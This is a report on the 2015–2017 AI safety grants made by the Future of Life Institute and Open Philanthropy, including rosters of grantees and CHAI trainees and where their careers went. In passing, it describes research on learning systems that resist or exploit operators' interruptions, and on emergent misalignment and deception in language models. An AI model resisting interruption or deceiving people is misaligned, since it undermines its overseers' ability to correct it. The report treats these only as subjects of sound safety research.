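# Did the 2015–2017 seed funding for AI safety research build a lasting field?

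## The grants of 2015–2017 and what would count as a lasting field

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, especially powerful future ones, from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as methods that help a system learn what people want or recognise situations its training did not prepare it for, and some concerns policy and forecasting. In 2014 hardly anyone did such work under that name. The two groups that did were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that relied mainly on mathematical logic. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, the blogger Peter (2016) recalled that in mid-2014 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was complaining that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI. The complaint was unfair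 to FHI and left out engineers who had spent decades proving software correct, but Peter thought it had some truth. By December 2016 he found one of MIRI's talks hard to tell from a safety talk by a speaker with mainstream AI affiliations.

AI safety research received its first sizeable grants between 2015 and 2017. They came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that distributed money from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In this report, "the early grants" means the AI safety research grants that these two funders made in those years. Whether the early grants built a lasting field depends on what they paid for and on what counts as a field.

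### From Puerto Rico to OpenAI

The grants followed the 2014 publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines that outthink people, and a conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought 79 people there over the first weekend of January 2015 to discuss the future of AI. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report*, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn paid for the whole conference. Shortly afterwards FLI published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", together with a list of research priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) credited the first drafts to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks; Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads FLI; and Daniel Dewey, then at FHI. The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft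 signed the letter, which had about 8,600 signatures by the end of the year.

Musk had been at the conference. On 15 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2015), which he advised, announced that he was giving $10 million, most of it for technical research, to a grants programme that FLI would run. FLI called for proposals almost at once. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications asking for about $100 million, and was delighted by the response given the short notice and unusual topic. FLI invited roughly the best quarter to write full proposals, and on 1 July it named the 37 winners of what this report calls the 2015 round. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that these teams would receive about $7 million over up to three years, and that the remaining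 $4 million of Musk's gift would go later to whichever areas looked most promising.

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described it as a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER together. The other 36 awards ranged from $20,000 to Russell's $342,727 and averaged about $145,000. Open Philanthropy staff noted with some surprise in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that many of the three-year projects had around $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. The round also funded work outside AI safety research in the narrow sense, including a study of human control over autonomous weapons, a project on the economics of automation and another on a code of ethics for AI researchers.

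Open Philanthropy got involved while FLI was still choosing which proposals to fund. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million, the share of Musk's gift that FLI had set aside for the round, would leave promising proposals unfunded. In about May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After the review panel met in late June, it settled on $1,186,000, which it thought would cover all the proposals the panel had rated strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates the award to August 2015. The extra money also got round a requirement that Musk's $6 million go out evenly, at $2 million of proposals a year for three years. Under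 that requirement, any project lasting only one or two years would have left part of the budget unspent.

Following its expert reviewers' advice, FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets, along with the length of the applications, had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and that it might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning is the technique behind nearly all of today's large AI systems, so a field that grew up around those systems need not have grown out of the projects FLI chose.

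In August 2016 Open Philanthropy granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Russell. Unlike a $145,000 project grant, a centre could hire people and keep them. Two of Russell's partners in the centre, Bart Selman at Cornell and Michael Wellman at Michigan, had also won awards in the 2015 round. Russell told Open Philanthropy that with full funding the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, so the grant paid for little more than its start.

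Over the next fifteen months Open Philanthropy gave MIRI general support twice, funded machine-learning groups at Stanford, Montreal and Berkeley, and in March 2017 pledged OpenAI $30 million. It also began paying some of FLI's running costs, with a grant that it lists as $100,000 for 2017. The table gives rounded, commonly reported sums for MIRI, OpenAI and the three university groups.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Basis for the sum |
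|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | FLI, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 projects of the 2015 round | $6,704,830 | Sum of the awards listed by the Future of Life Institute |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI, for the 2015 round (not additional to the row above) | $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley, to launch CHAI | $5,555,550 over five years | Open Philanthropy |
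| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI, general support | $500,000 | Commonly reported |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, general support | $30 million over three years | Commonly reported |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Groups at Stanford, Montreal and Berkeley | About $5 million in all | Commonly reported |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI, general support | $3.75 million over three years | Commonly reported |
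| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FLI, general support | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The OpenAI grant is larger than all the other rows in the table combined. OpenAI already had pledges of a billion dollars from its founders and their friends, so it isn't reasonable to credit the grant with creating the organization. The money also came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, so it isn't reasonable to count all of it as spending on safety research. Without the OpenAI grant, the early grants in the table total about $22 million.

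### Three totals for one round

Accounts of the period put the 2015 round at $6.5 million, $7 million or $7.1 million, and all three figures come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI announced "about $7 million" on 1 July 2015. Its report for that year used both $7 million and $7.1 million, and its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) used $7.1 million. Its current page for the programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The $11 million in the headline of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* combines Open Philanthropy's contribution with all of Musk's $10 million.

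The figures disagree mostly because they measure different sums. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 made $7,186,000 available, which FLI presumably rounded to $7 million and $7.1 million. The 37 awards FLI listed add up to $6,704,830, about $480,000 less. Money left over because of the rule of equal yearly payments might account for the difference, though FLI has not explained it. Peer review cannot, since FLI spent under $60,000 on it, at most 2 per cent of its $2.9 million budget for 2015.

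The $6.5 million may be what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid out. Research grants made up 89 per cent of its $2.9 million spending in 2015, 84 per cent of $2.6 million in 2016 and, according to FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), 61 per cent of $2 million in 2017. That comes to about $6.0 million. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), some payments to the first teams continued into 2018, when a second round gave $2 million of Musk's money to ten new teams. A final figure near $6.5 million is therefore plausible, but this estimate is too rough to confirm it, because FLI rounded its 2017 spending to a whole number of millions. For judging the round, $6.7 million is the best figure for what the projects were due to receive and $7.2 million for what the donors made available.

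### What the funders said they wanted

Musk's stated purpose was "research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity", and FLI described its programme in nearly the same words. FLI also cared about the standing of the movement for beneficial AI, and in his message for 2015 Tegmark was delighted that it had gone "mainstream".

Open Philanthropy saw the 2015 round as a chance to engage in "early-stage field-building", and valued it partly because no one had issued a formal call for proposals on the subject before. It thought it was too early to say which lines of research would prove useful, so it wanted to fund a wide spread of them. It also wanted the academics who applied to feel that they had not wasted their time, because good applicants who were rejected might never come back. Its 2017 review described the grant as "primarily aimed at helping grow and develop the field of AI safety",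 and conceded that this made success hard to assess. The CHAI grant had the same purpose, "establishing AI safety research as a field". For that grant, Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that two years on the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

This method was carefully considered. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) reviews the histories of bioethics, American geriatrics, the conservative legal movement, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology and other young fields, several of which philanthropists had tried to enlarge. Open Philanthropy's summary of the main lesson was that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, centres, calls for proposals) have mostly been tried and often work. This probably slightly overstates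 their success rate, since few histories are written about fields that received a donor's money and then vanished.

The right way to judge Open Philanthropy's money is therefore by the question Open Philanthropy set itself, not by counting useful results from the 37 projects.

### A funded topic and a field

In its report for 2016, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by its grantees, the people named as leads of funded projects. It counted 33 papers in 2017. These counts show that the 37 funded teams were active, but $6.7 million spent on any other subject would have produced much the same numbers.

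Some of the papers were also barely about AI safety. FLI's list for 2016 includes "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, on how to build a learning system that does not come to resist or exploit its operators' interruptions. That is AI safety research by any definition. The same list includes a paper from Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford on the Fourier analysis of hash functions, whose link to safety is that it gives guarantees about the accuracy of a kind of probabilistic calculation. It may be excellent work, but whether it belongs to the field depends on how the field is defined. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it had become more concerned about projects that "nominally address" safety while the researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway.

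Nanotechnology is an example of a topic that flourished while its original research programme did not. The word first became popular as a name for machines built molecule by molecule. When large public budgets for "nanotechnology" arrived after 2000, most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, and very little went to molecular machines.

Unlike a funded topic, a research field keeps attracting people and money, and its researchers keep judging one another's work, even if the first funders leave. Five signs would show that AI safety research has become a field.

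1. The early recipients still work on it.
2. The groups that the early grants supported survive, or have left successors.
3. People enter who have no tie to the early money.
4. Other funders pay.
5. Output grows as a share of AI research, and not only in number.

The first mark is the easiest to misjudge. Judging the 2015 round by the grantees who are still visible is survivorship bias, and the only way to avoid it is to look up all 37, including the ones nobody mentions. Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, both 2015 grantees, are well known in AI safety today, but they come to mind because they stayed, and a list of such names makes the round look very successful. The second mark should be applied more generously. FHI closed in 2024, but that alone doesn't make it a failure, because others can take on a closed group's people and questions.

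The first two tests, devoted people and surviving organisations, are not enough without the rest. A circle of friends with one loyal donor can pass both indefinitely. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, has passed both for about half a century and is still nowhere near an accepted branch of medicine.

For that reason the third and fourth marks should count most, and both need strict reading. A newcomer has "no tie" only if no early grant paid for their training or post and no group that lived on the early grants recruited them. Trainees, the students and staff whom a grantee paid from the grant, are a sign that the money spread, but they are not independent entrants. Similarly, a new funding organisation may be distributing money from an existing donor. According to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative started in 2017 with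 Tallinn funding its grants. It was formally a new source of support, but Tallinn had already paid for the Puerto Rico conference. Funding from a government agency, or from a company with its own reasons for wanting the research, would be better evidence.

The fifth mark accounts for the growth of AI research as a whole, which has been enormous since 2015. If safety papers and AI papers overall both increased tenfold, safety's share of AI research would be unchanged.

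### Why lasting is not the same as being caused

If all five marks hold today, there is a field and it has lasted, but that does not show that the early grants built it. The effect of the grants is the difference between the field as it is and the field as it would have been had FLI and Open Philanthropy given nothing. Nobody can observe that counterfactual field, and the five marks describe only the actual one.

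A good deal of respectable concern about AI safety existed before the early grants and helped to bring them about, which is a reason for caution in crediting them with the field's growth. Musk explained his gift by pointing to the open letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Peter, writing soon afterwards, thought that *Superintelligence* had catalysed a large part of the change, and AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) dated the field's fast growth from the book's publication. The grants may still have had a large effect. But a researcher who read Bostrom in 2014, signed the letter in 2015 and joined a safety team in 2017 would count under the third mark even if Musk had given nothing.

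The conference, the letter and the grants came so close together that even the people involved could not separate their effects. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy said that the National Science Foundation, the main US public funder of basic research, had put language similar to FLI's into a call for proposals after its programme director contacted Russell. That looks like the fourth mark, but the director had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Open Philanthropy was not sure that the 2015 grant round had contributed. It also suspected a link between the round's publicity and an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but said it had no specific evidence.

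"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which the *Timeline of AI safety* wiki lists as a landmark, is similarly hard to credit to the grants. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, held awards from the 2015 round, and a third, Amodei, had helped to pick the winners. Amodei and two other co-authors worked at Google, which did not need grants. The round may have made the paper possible, or the funders may have had the good judgment to recognize people who were already going to write it.

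A good grant panel chooses the people most likely to keep working on AI safety, so a high rate of persistence among grantees may reflect the panel's judgment and be weak evidence that the money helped. Open Philanthropy expected from the start that some of the winning projects would have found support elsewhere. By 2017 it thought that the marginal effect of its own $1,186,000 on the growth of the field was "probably relatively small", since the round would have gone ahead anyway. This assessment is fairly credible because the funder was playing down its own grant, but it covers only the top-up, not Musk's $6 million.

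A poor score on the first two marks would not prove the money wasted either, because a grantee may drop the subject after a student has picked it up, and a closed centre may have trained half the staff of its successors. The marks could also miss an effect on timing. If the field was coming anyway and the grants only brought it forward by three years, all five marks would be the same in 2026 with or without the grants. The grants' whole effect would be that people did some work in, say, 2018 instead of 2021.

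## Where the 37 grantees of 2015 went

FLI published the name, position and award of every winner of the 2015 round, so anyone can look them up and check whether they still work on AI safety. For each winner, it matters whether they were already working on the dangers of advanced AI before the grant and what they work on in late 2026.

### The roster

In the roster below, a grantee counts as already committed if, before FLI called for proposals in January 2015, he or she had done sustained work on the dangers of advanced AI or had worked for a group devoted to them. Twelve grantees meet this definition, and the other 25 count as drawn in from another specialty. Open Philanthropy made a similar count in 2017. It judged that eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it separately counted two more grants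 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and its summer school. The total of ten is close to 12, but Open Philanthropy did not name the eight, so there is no way to match the two lists person by person.

Outcomes are harder to sort. "Mainly" means that most of a person's latest known work is AI safety research in the narrow sense, which excludes autonomous weapons and codes of ethics. "Partly" means that such research is a substantial part of their work, or that they work on the harms of present-day AI. "Other research" covers people who returned to their earlier subject, never left it, or took up a new one. "Unknown" means that no work since 2023 is commonly reported. In doubtful cases, the latest work determines the category, even if older work is better known, and the roster also gives the category that a stricter or more generous reader would choose.

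The posts and awards come from the Future of Life Institute's report for 2015. The later work is as commonly reported, mostly up to 2025, except for Evans's, which comes from his own page as of 2026. Checking with every employer would probably change where a few people are listed.

| Grantee | Post in 2015 | Award | Latest known work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Already committed** | | | | |
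| Nick Bostrom | Oxford | $1,500,000 | Strategy for advanced AI | Mainly (strict: partly) |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | $50,000 | AI alignment and testing | Mainly |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism | $119,670 | AI strategy | Mainly (strict: partly) |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | $227,212 | Misbehaviour in language models | Mainly |
| Katja Grace | MIRI | $49,310 | AI forecasting | Mainly |
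| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | $342,727 | Human-compatible AI | Mainly |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | $88,050 | Understanding and overseeing AI models | Mainly |
| Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | $100,000 | Global catastrophic risks, including AI | Partly (generous: mainly) |
| Anna Salamon | CFAR | $111,757 | Training in reasoning | Outside research |
| Kaj Sotala | Theiss Research | $20,000 | Coaching and writing | Outside research |
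| Benya Fallenstein | MIRI | $250,000 | Not commonly reported | Unknown |
| Ramana Kumar | Cambridge | $36,750 | Formerly safety research at DeepMind | Unknown (generous: mainly) |
| **Drawn in** | | | | |
| Seth Herd | Colorado | $98,400 | Alignment of brain-like AI | Mainly (strict: partly) |
| Peter Asaro | The New School | $116,974 | Autonomous weapons | Partly (strict: other) |
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke | $200,000 | Cooperative and moral AI | Partly (generous: mainly) |
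| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | $200,000 | Robust machine learning | Partly |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | $255,160 | Building and evaluating language models | Partly |
| Heather Roff | Denver | $136,918 | Military AI | Partly (strict: other) |
| Francesca Rossi | Padova | $275,000 | AI ethics at IBM | Partly (strict: other) |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale | $180,000 | Machine ethics and governance | Partly (strict: other) |
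| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | $50,000 | Trustworthy machine learning | Partly (generous: mainly) |
| Alex Aiken | Stanford | $100,813 | Programming languages | Other research |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | $250,000 | Generative models | Other research |
| Fuxin Li | Georgia Tech | $121,642 | Computer vision | Other research |
| David Parkes | Harvard | $200,000 | Economics and computation | Other research |
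| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Proofs about physical systems | Other research (generous: partly) |
| Benjamin Rubinstein | Melbourne | $98,532 | Security of machine learning | Other research (generous: partly) |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | $24,950 | Automated reasoning | Other research (generous: partly) |
| Moshe Vardi | Rice | $69,000 | Logic in computer science | Other research |
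| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | AI for finance | Other research |
| Daniel Weld | Washington | $200,000 | People working with AI | Other research |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | $200,000 | Trading agents, game theory | Other research (generous: partly) |
| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | $125,000 | Systems of many agents | Other research |
| Brian Ziebart | Illinois at Chicago | $134,247 | Machine learning | Other research |
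| Long Ouyang | Theiss Research | $99,750 | Formerly human feedback at OpenAI | Unknown (generous: mainly) |
| Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA, Switzerland | $196,650 | Not commonly reported | Unknown |
| Michael Webb | Stanford | $76,318 | Formerly the economics of AI | Unknown |

### Who stayed

Counting the rows gives this table.

| Entry | Mainly AI safety | Partly | Other research | Outside research | Unknown | Total |
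|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already committed | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Drawn in | 1 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| All | 8 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 37 |

Seven of the 12 committed grantees still work mainly on AI safety, compared with one of the 25 whom the round drew in. Eight names picked at random from the 37 would include seven or more of the committed 12 about once in 1,900 tries, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The most likely explanation is that people who cared about the problem before anyone offered them money for it kept caring about it.

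Thirteen of the 25 are in other research, and many of them never really left their old subject. Platzer's project was to extend KeYmaera, a tool he had already built and used to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and he has continued to develop similar tools. Wellman worked on automated trading before and after the grant, and used the grant to study the dangers of such trading. The 13 received about $1.9 million in total, or 29 per cent of the round. The eight who now work mainly on AI safety received $2.5 million, but $1.5 million of that went to Bostrom's centre. Excluding the centre, the group received 19 per cent of the remaining money.

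FLI arguably never needed 25 professors to change fields, because the drawn-in group included people of very high standing. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society in the United States, when he won his award. Veloso had been president before him, and Selman and Rossi became presidents later. Open Philanthropy's 2017 review listed greater legitimacy for AI safety research among the round's benefits. A past or future AAAI president who spends a tenth of her time on the subject may add more legitimacy than a full-time postdoc, but the outcome column can't show this.

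### Sorting the doubtful cases the other way

Some entries in the outcome column are debatable. Bostrom's 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*, is about what people would do with their lives if AI solved their practical problems, which is not obviously safety research. Conitzer's laboratory studies how AI agents might cooperate, which could well count fully as safety research. The next table reclassifies every doubtful case in one direction and then in the other.

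| Sorting | Committed, now mainly on AI safety | Drawn in, now mainly on AI safety | All, mainly | All, mainly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 of 12 | 0 of 25 | 5 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| As in the roster | 7 of 12 | 1 of 25 | 8 of 37 | 17 of 37 |
| Generous | 9 of 12 | 4 of 25 | 13 of 37 | 23 of 37 |

The share of all grantees still working mainly on AI safety therefore lies somewhere between 14 and 35 per cent, so the 22 per cent from the roster is only a rough estimate. The gap between the two groups remains under both ways of sorting the grantees.

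Some classifications in the entry column are doubtful too. Asaro, Roff and Wallach had worked for years on autonomous weapons or the ethics of machines, so "drawn in from another specialty" fits them poorly. Russell is counted as committed, but he had spent most of his career on AI in general and turned to the problem of controlling it only shortly before the grants. If those three move to the committed group and Russell moves to the drawn-in group, 6 of 14 committed grantees and 2 of 23 drawn-in grantees now work mainly on AI safety. The gap narrows, but committed grantees are still about five times as likely to have stayed.

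In 1994 Weld and Oren Etzioni published a paper on how to give software agents something like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. His 2015 project started from much the same complaint, that planning programs do not account for harm, but one paper two decades earlier is too little to count as commitment.

### Two who went to OpenAI

In 2015 Paul Christiano was a graduate student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley who had already written about controlling AI. He received $50,000 for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". A person cannot approve every decision of a fast and capable system, but an unsupervised system may pursue the wrong goal. Christiano proposed that the system should do what its operator would have done if involved. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, he planned to study two difficulties with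 this approach. The system may predict the operator wrongly, and the operator may not understand the decision well enough for the prediction to be useful.

Christiano went on to OpenAI, where he was the lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. *Timeline of AI safety* dates his departure, and the founding of his Alignment Research Center, to around 2021. In April 2024 the US government named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its 2016 report that Christiano had considered how people can supervise increasingly powerful AIs, which also broadly describes his work over the next ten years. It is unclear whether the $50,000 grant had much to do with this, because he had chosen the subject before he applied.

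Long Ouyang took a stranger route to OpenAI. He had trained as a cognitive scientist at Stanford, and he held his $99,750 award through Theiss Research, a non-profit that administers grants for independent researchers. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*, wrote that the project aimed to make computers do the tasks people actually want done. Ouyang worked on program synthesis, in which a user gives a few examples and the computer writes a program to fit them. He complained that such tools were "truthful rather than helpful". A user who wants words beginning with the letter a may get back the single letter "a", which meets the request but is useless. Human listeners rarely make this mistake because they consider why the speaker chose those words, and Ouyang wanted software to do the same.

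In 2022 he was the first author of OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which the company had trained with human feedback to follow its users' instructions. The resemblance to his 2015 proposal is striking, but there is no other evidence of a connection. Kumar's profile came too early to connect the two, and a cognitive scientist interested in what people mean by their requests would have been a natural hire for OpenAI with or without the FLI award.

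Neither man appears as a grant recipient in FLI's list of publications for 2016, which credits papers to 18 of the 37 grantees. Fallenstein, whose present work is unknown, has the most papers on that list, with six. Ranking the grantees by publications at the end of 2016 would have put two of the round's most influential researchers at the bottom.

### Evans, Steinhardt and Liang

Owain Evans was at Oxford when he won $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people value from their behaviour. People procrastinate, plan badly and act on impulse, but existing methods assumed that they choose the best available action. A machine using those methods would infer that someone who procrastinates and misses a deadline wanted to miss it. FLI lists two early papers under his grant, both written with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, that include these failings in the model of the person.

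Evans now leads a team in Berkeley, and his current work has little to do with the research that the 2015 grant funded. He lists his current focus as emergent misalignment, out-of-context reasoning and deception. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general. Out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to use facts from its training that are not in the prompt. Since he is known for a different line of research from the one the grant funded, the grant probably helped by keeping a promising researcher in the field while it was small.

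Katja Grace's award worked in the same way on a smaller scale. In July 2015, Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that FLI's $49,310, together with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. AI Impacts still exists and is best known for its surveys asking AI researchers when they expect machines to outperform people. FLI's award was small compared with a professor's budget, but it was most of the project's known funding for about a year.

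Jacob Steinhardt's own award, $88,050, paid for a summer programme for exceptionally gifted high-school students, with classes on AI and on choosing a career that does a lot of good. He was then a doctoral student of Percy Liang at Stanford, and his research is listed instead under Liang's $255,160 award. FLI credits that award with a 2016 paper by the two of them on estimating how often a model is wrong without knowing any of the right answers, which matters because nobody supplies right answers once a system is in use. Their method assumes that the evidence about each case divides into parts that are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. The error rate can then be estimated from the pattern of agreement and disagreement between the parts.

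In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy adds that the round supported a workshop Steinhardt ran at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of that field's main meetings, and that the workshop seemed to have been good for field-building. Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, so this assessment isn't independent. He became a professor at Berkeley and in 2024 co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI models. He is the clearest example of a researcher whose career was connected to the 2015 round at several points, though he was committed to the subject before any of them.

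Liang came from natural language research. His proposal named three obstacles to safe deployment: systems that fit their training data without learning the values behind it, systems that fail in conditions unlike those of their training, and systems that cannot detect when this has happened. Besides the paper with Steinhardt, FLI credits his award with one on a program that answers only if every model consistent with its training data would give the same answer, and otherwise outputs "don't know". Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Stanford went to his group, so the 2015 award was followed by more safety funding. He has since become better known for directing Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which compares different companies' large language models on common tests. He also co-founded Together AI, a company that sells computing for open models. Only some of this work bears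 on safety, hence "partly".

### Three established professors

FLI gave exactly $200,000 to each of seven academics, all of whom it had drawn in from other specialties. Two of them, Dietterich and Conitzer, still work partly on AI safety. The other five, including Veloso, do other research.

Thomas Dietterich's project was about "unknown unknowns", the situations that a system's designers did not anticipate. Instead of picking whatever action looked best on average, his system was to rule out unsafe actions first, and to ask a person for help when it could not handle a situation. In 2015 he told FLI that the grant "will launch work" on the subject. This slightly overstated the grant's role, as his group had published on anomaly detection, the recognition of cases unlike those seen before, by 2013. The award gave this existing interest a new purpose and a larger audience. The 2016 paper that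 FLI credits to the award extends the earlier work by working out how many examples a detector needs before it can recognise rare patterns reliably. Dietterich also made robust AI the subject of his presidential address to the AAAI in 2016, and he kept working on the problem after he became an emeritus professor.

Vincent Conitzer's career is the best evidence that the round could change one. He was a game theorist at Duke, and his award paid for a team that included the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. They wanted to build an AI system that makes plausible moral judgments. Most systems looked only at the consequences of an action, whereas people also consider rights, promises, intentions and family roles. The team planned to use surveys and machine learning to find out which of these features matter to people, then game theory and voting theory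 to weigh them against one another. A first paper appeared at the AAAI's 2017 conference, and the three published a book together, *Moral AI*, in 2024. By then Conitzer had moved to Carnegie Mellon and started a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI. Since the same three people kept working on the same subject, the 2015 award very likely played some part, though Conitzer might have come to his collaborators' questions without it because all three were at Duke.

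Manuela Veloso's grant produced the research she had promised, though she later took a job outside AI safety. Her group at Carnegie Mellon had built CoBots, wheeled robots that find their own way around an office building. The award paid for research on making such robots explain themselves, and FLI credits it with two papers from 2016. They describe how a robot can turn the log of a journey into a spoken account, with more or less detail depending on what the listener wants to know. In 2018 Veloso went to the bank JPMorgan to lead its AI research. Explaining a machine's decisions also matters to a bank, so some of this work may have carried over.

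### Five famous names

Of the 37 winners of the 2015 round, 8 work mainly on AI safety, or at most 13 on the generous sorting. Someone who follows the field today would probably name Bostrom, Russell, Christiano, Evans and Steinhardt, who all work mainly on AI safety. Judging by these five alone, it would be natural to conclude that nearly everyone FLI funded stayed, and that its $6.7 million got it the leaders of a new field.

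Judging by these five alone is misleading in another way, which is probably more serious. All of them were committed to the field before the round, so they are not evidence that the money brought anyone in. Two-thirds of the grantees, 25 people, came from other specialties, and only one of them is now mainly in the field. He is Seth Herd, a brain modeller far less famous than the five, who spent years on other work before turning to alignment full-time.

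This is an unusual form of survivorship bias, because most of the 25 did not become obscure. Ermon is one of the best-known researchers on the methods behind AI image generators, Vardi is among the most honoured logicians in computer science, and Wooldridge is well known in Britain for speaking about AI. People don't think of them as FLI grantees because they are famous for something else.

The rate of 8 in 37 does not by itself show that the grants failed. The natural comparison is with the 260 or so applicants whom FLI turned down, but FLI did not publish their names. If 2 per cent of them now work mainly on AI safety, the grantees' 22 per cent is impressive, but if 20 per cent do, the grants made no visible difference to whether people stayed. The current work of five grantees is unknown, but even if all five were working on AI safety, the total would rise only to 13.

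The 25 drawn-in grantees received about $152,000 each on average, and most already had a salary and a research programme. Few established professors would change fields for that amount. The money was more likely to change the careers of students it helped to pay.

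## Where the students and trainees went

Few of the 2015 awards could have paid for a whole doctorate. The students the early grants were most likely to shape were at CHAI, the Berkeley centre launched in August 2016 with money from Open Philanthropy. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) put the number of students there at roughly 25.

CHAI does not publish which grant paid which student, and some students had fellowships from elsewhere. The roster below therefore includes everyone CHAI counts as a doctoral student, however they were funded, who was at Berkeley at some point between 2016 and 2021 and has since finished or left. Most of the 18 names and posts come from CHAI's online directory, *Our People*. The directory's alumni list omits Andrea Bajcsy, but *Progress Report* (Russell 2023) names her among that year's four graduates. Where CHAI gives only one post, it appears in both columns.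 The last column uses the same categories as the roster of grantees.

| Trainee | Doctorate | First post | Latest post | AI safety now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–17 | Professor, Stanford | Same | Partly |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013–18 | Waymo (self-driving cars) | Professor, Princeton | Partly (generous: mainly) |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–20 | Professor, MIT | Same | Mainly |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–20 | DeepMind, safety team | Same | Mainly |
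| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–21 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI | Partly |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–20 | Cruise (self-driving cars) | Same | Other research |
| Vael Gates | 2016–21 | Postdoc, Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI | Mainly (strict: outside research) |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–23 | DeepMind | Same | Other research |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–22 | Postdoc | Meta | Partly |
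| Adam Gleave | 2017–23 | Founder, FAR AI | Same | Mainly |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–22 | Director, Center for AI Safety | Same | Mainly |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–24 | OpenAI, safety team | Same | Mainly |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–24 | OpenAI | Same | Unknown (generous: mainly) |
| Lawrence Chan | Not given | Redwood Research | METR | Mainly |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | Research manager, MATS | Same | Mainly (strict: outside research) |
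| Scott Emmons | Not given | Google DeepMind | Same | Mainly |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Finished 2022–23 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Same | Partly |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Finished 2022–23 | Postdoc, Berkeley | Same | Other research |

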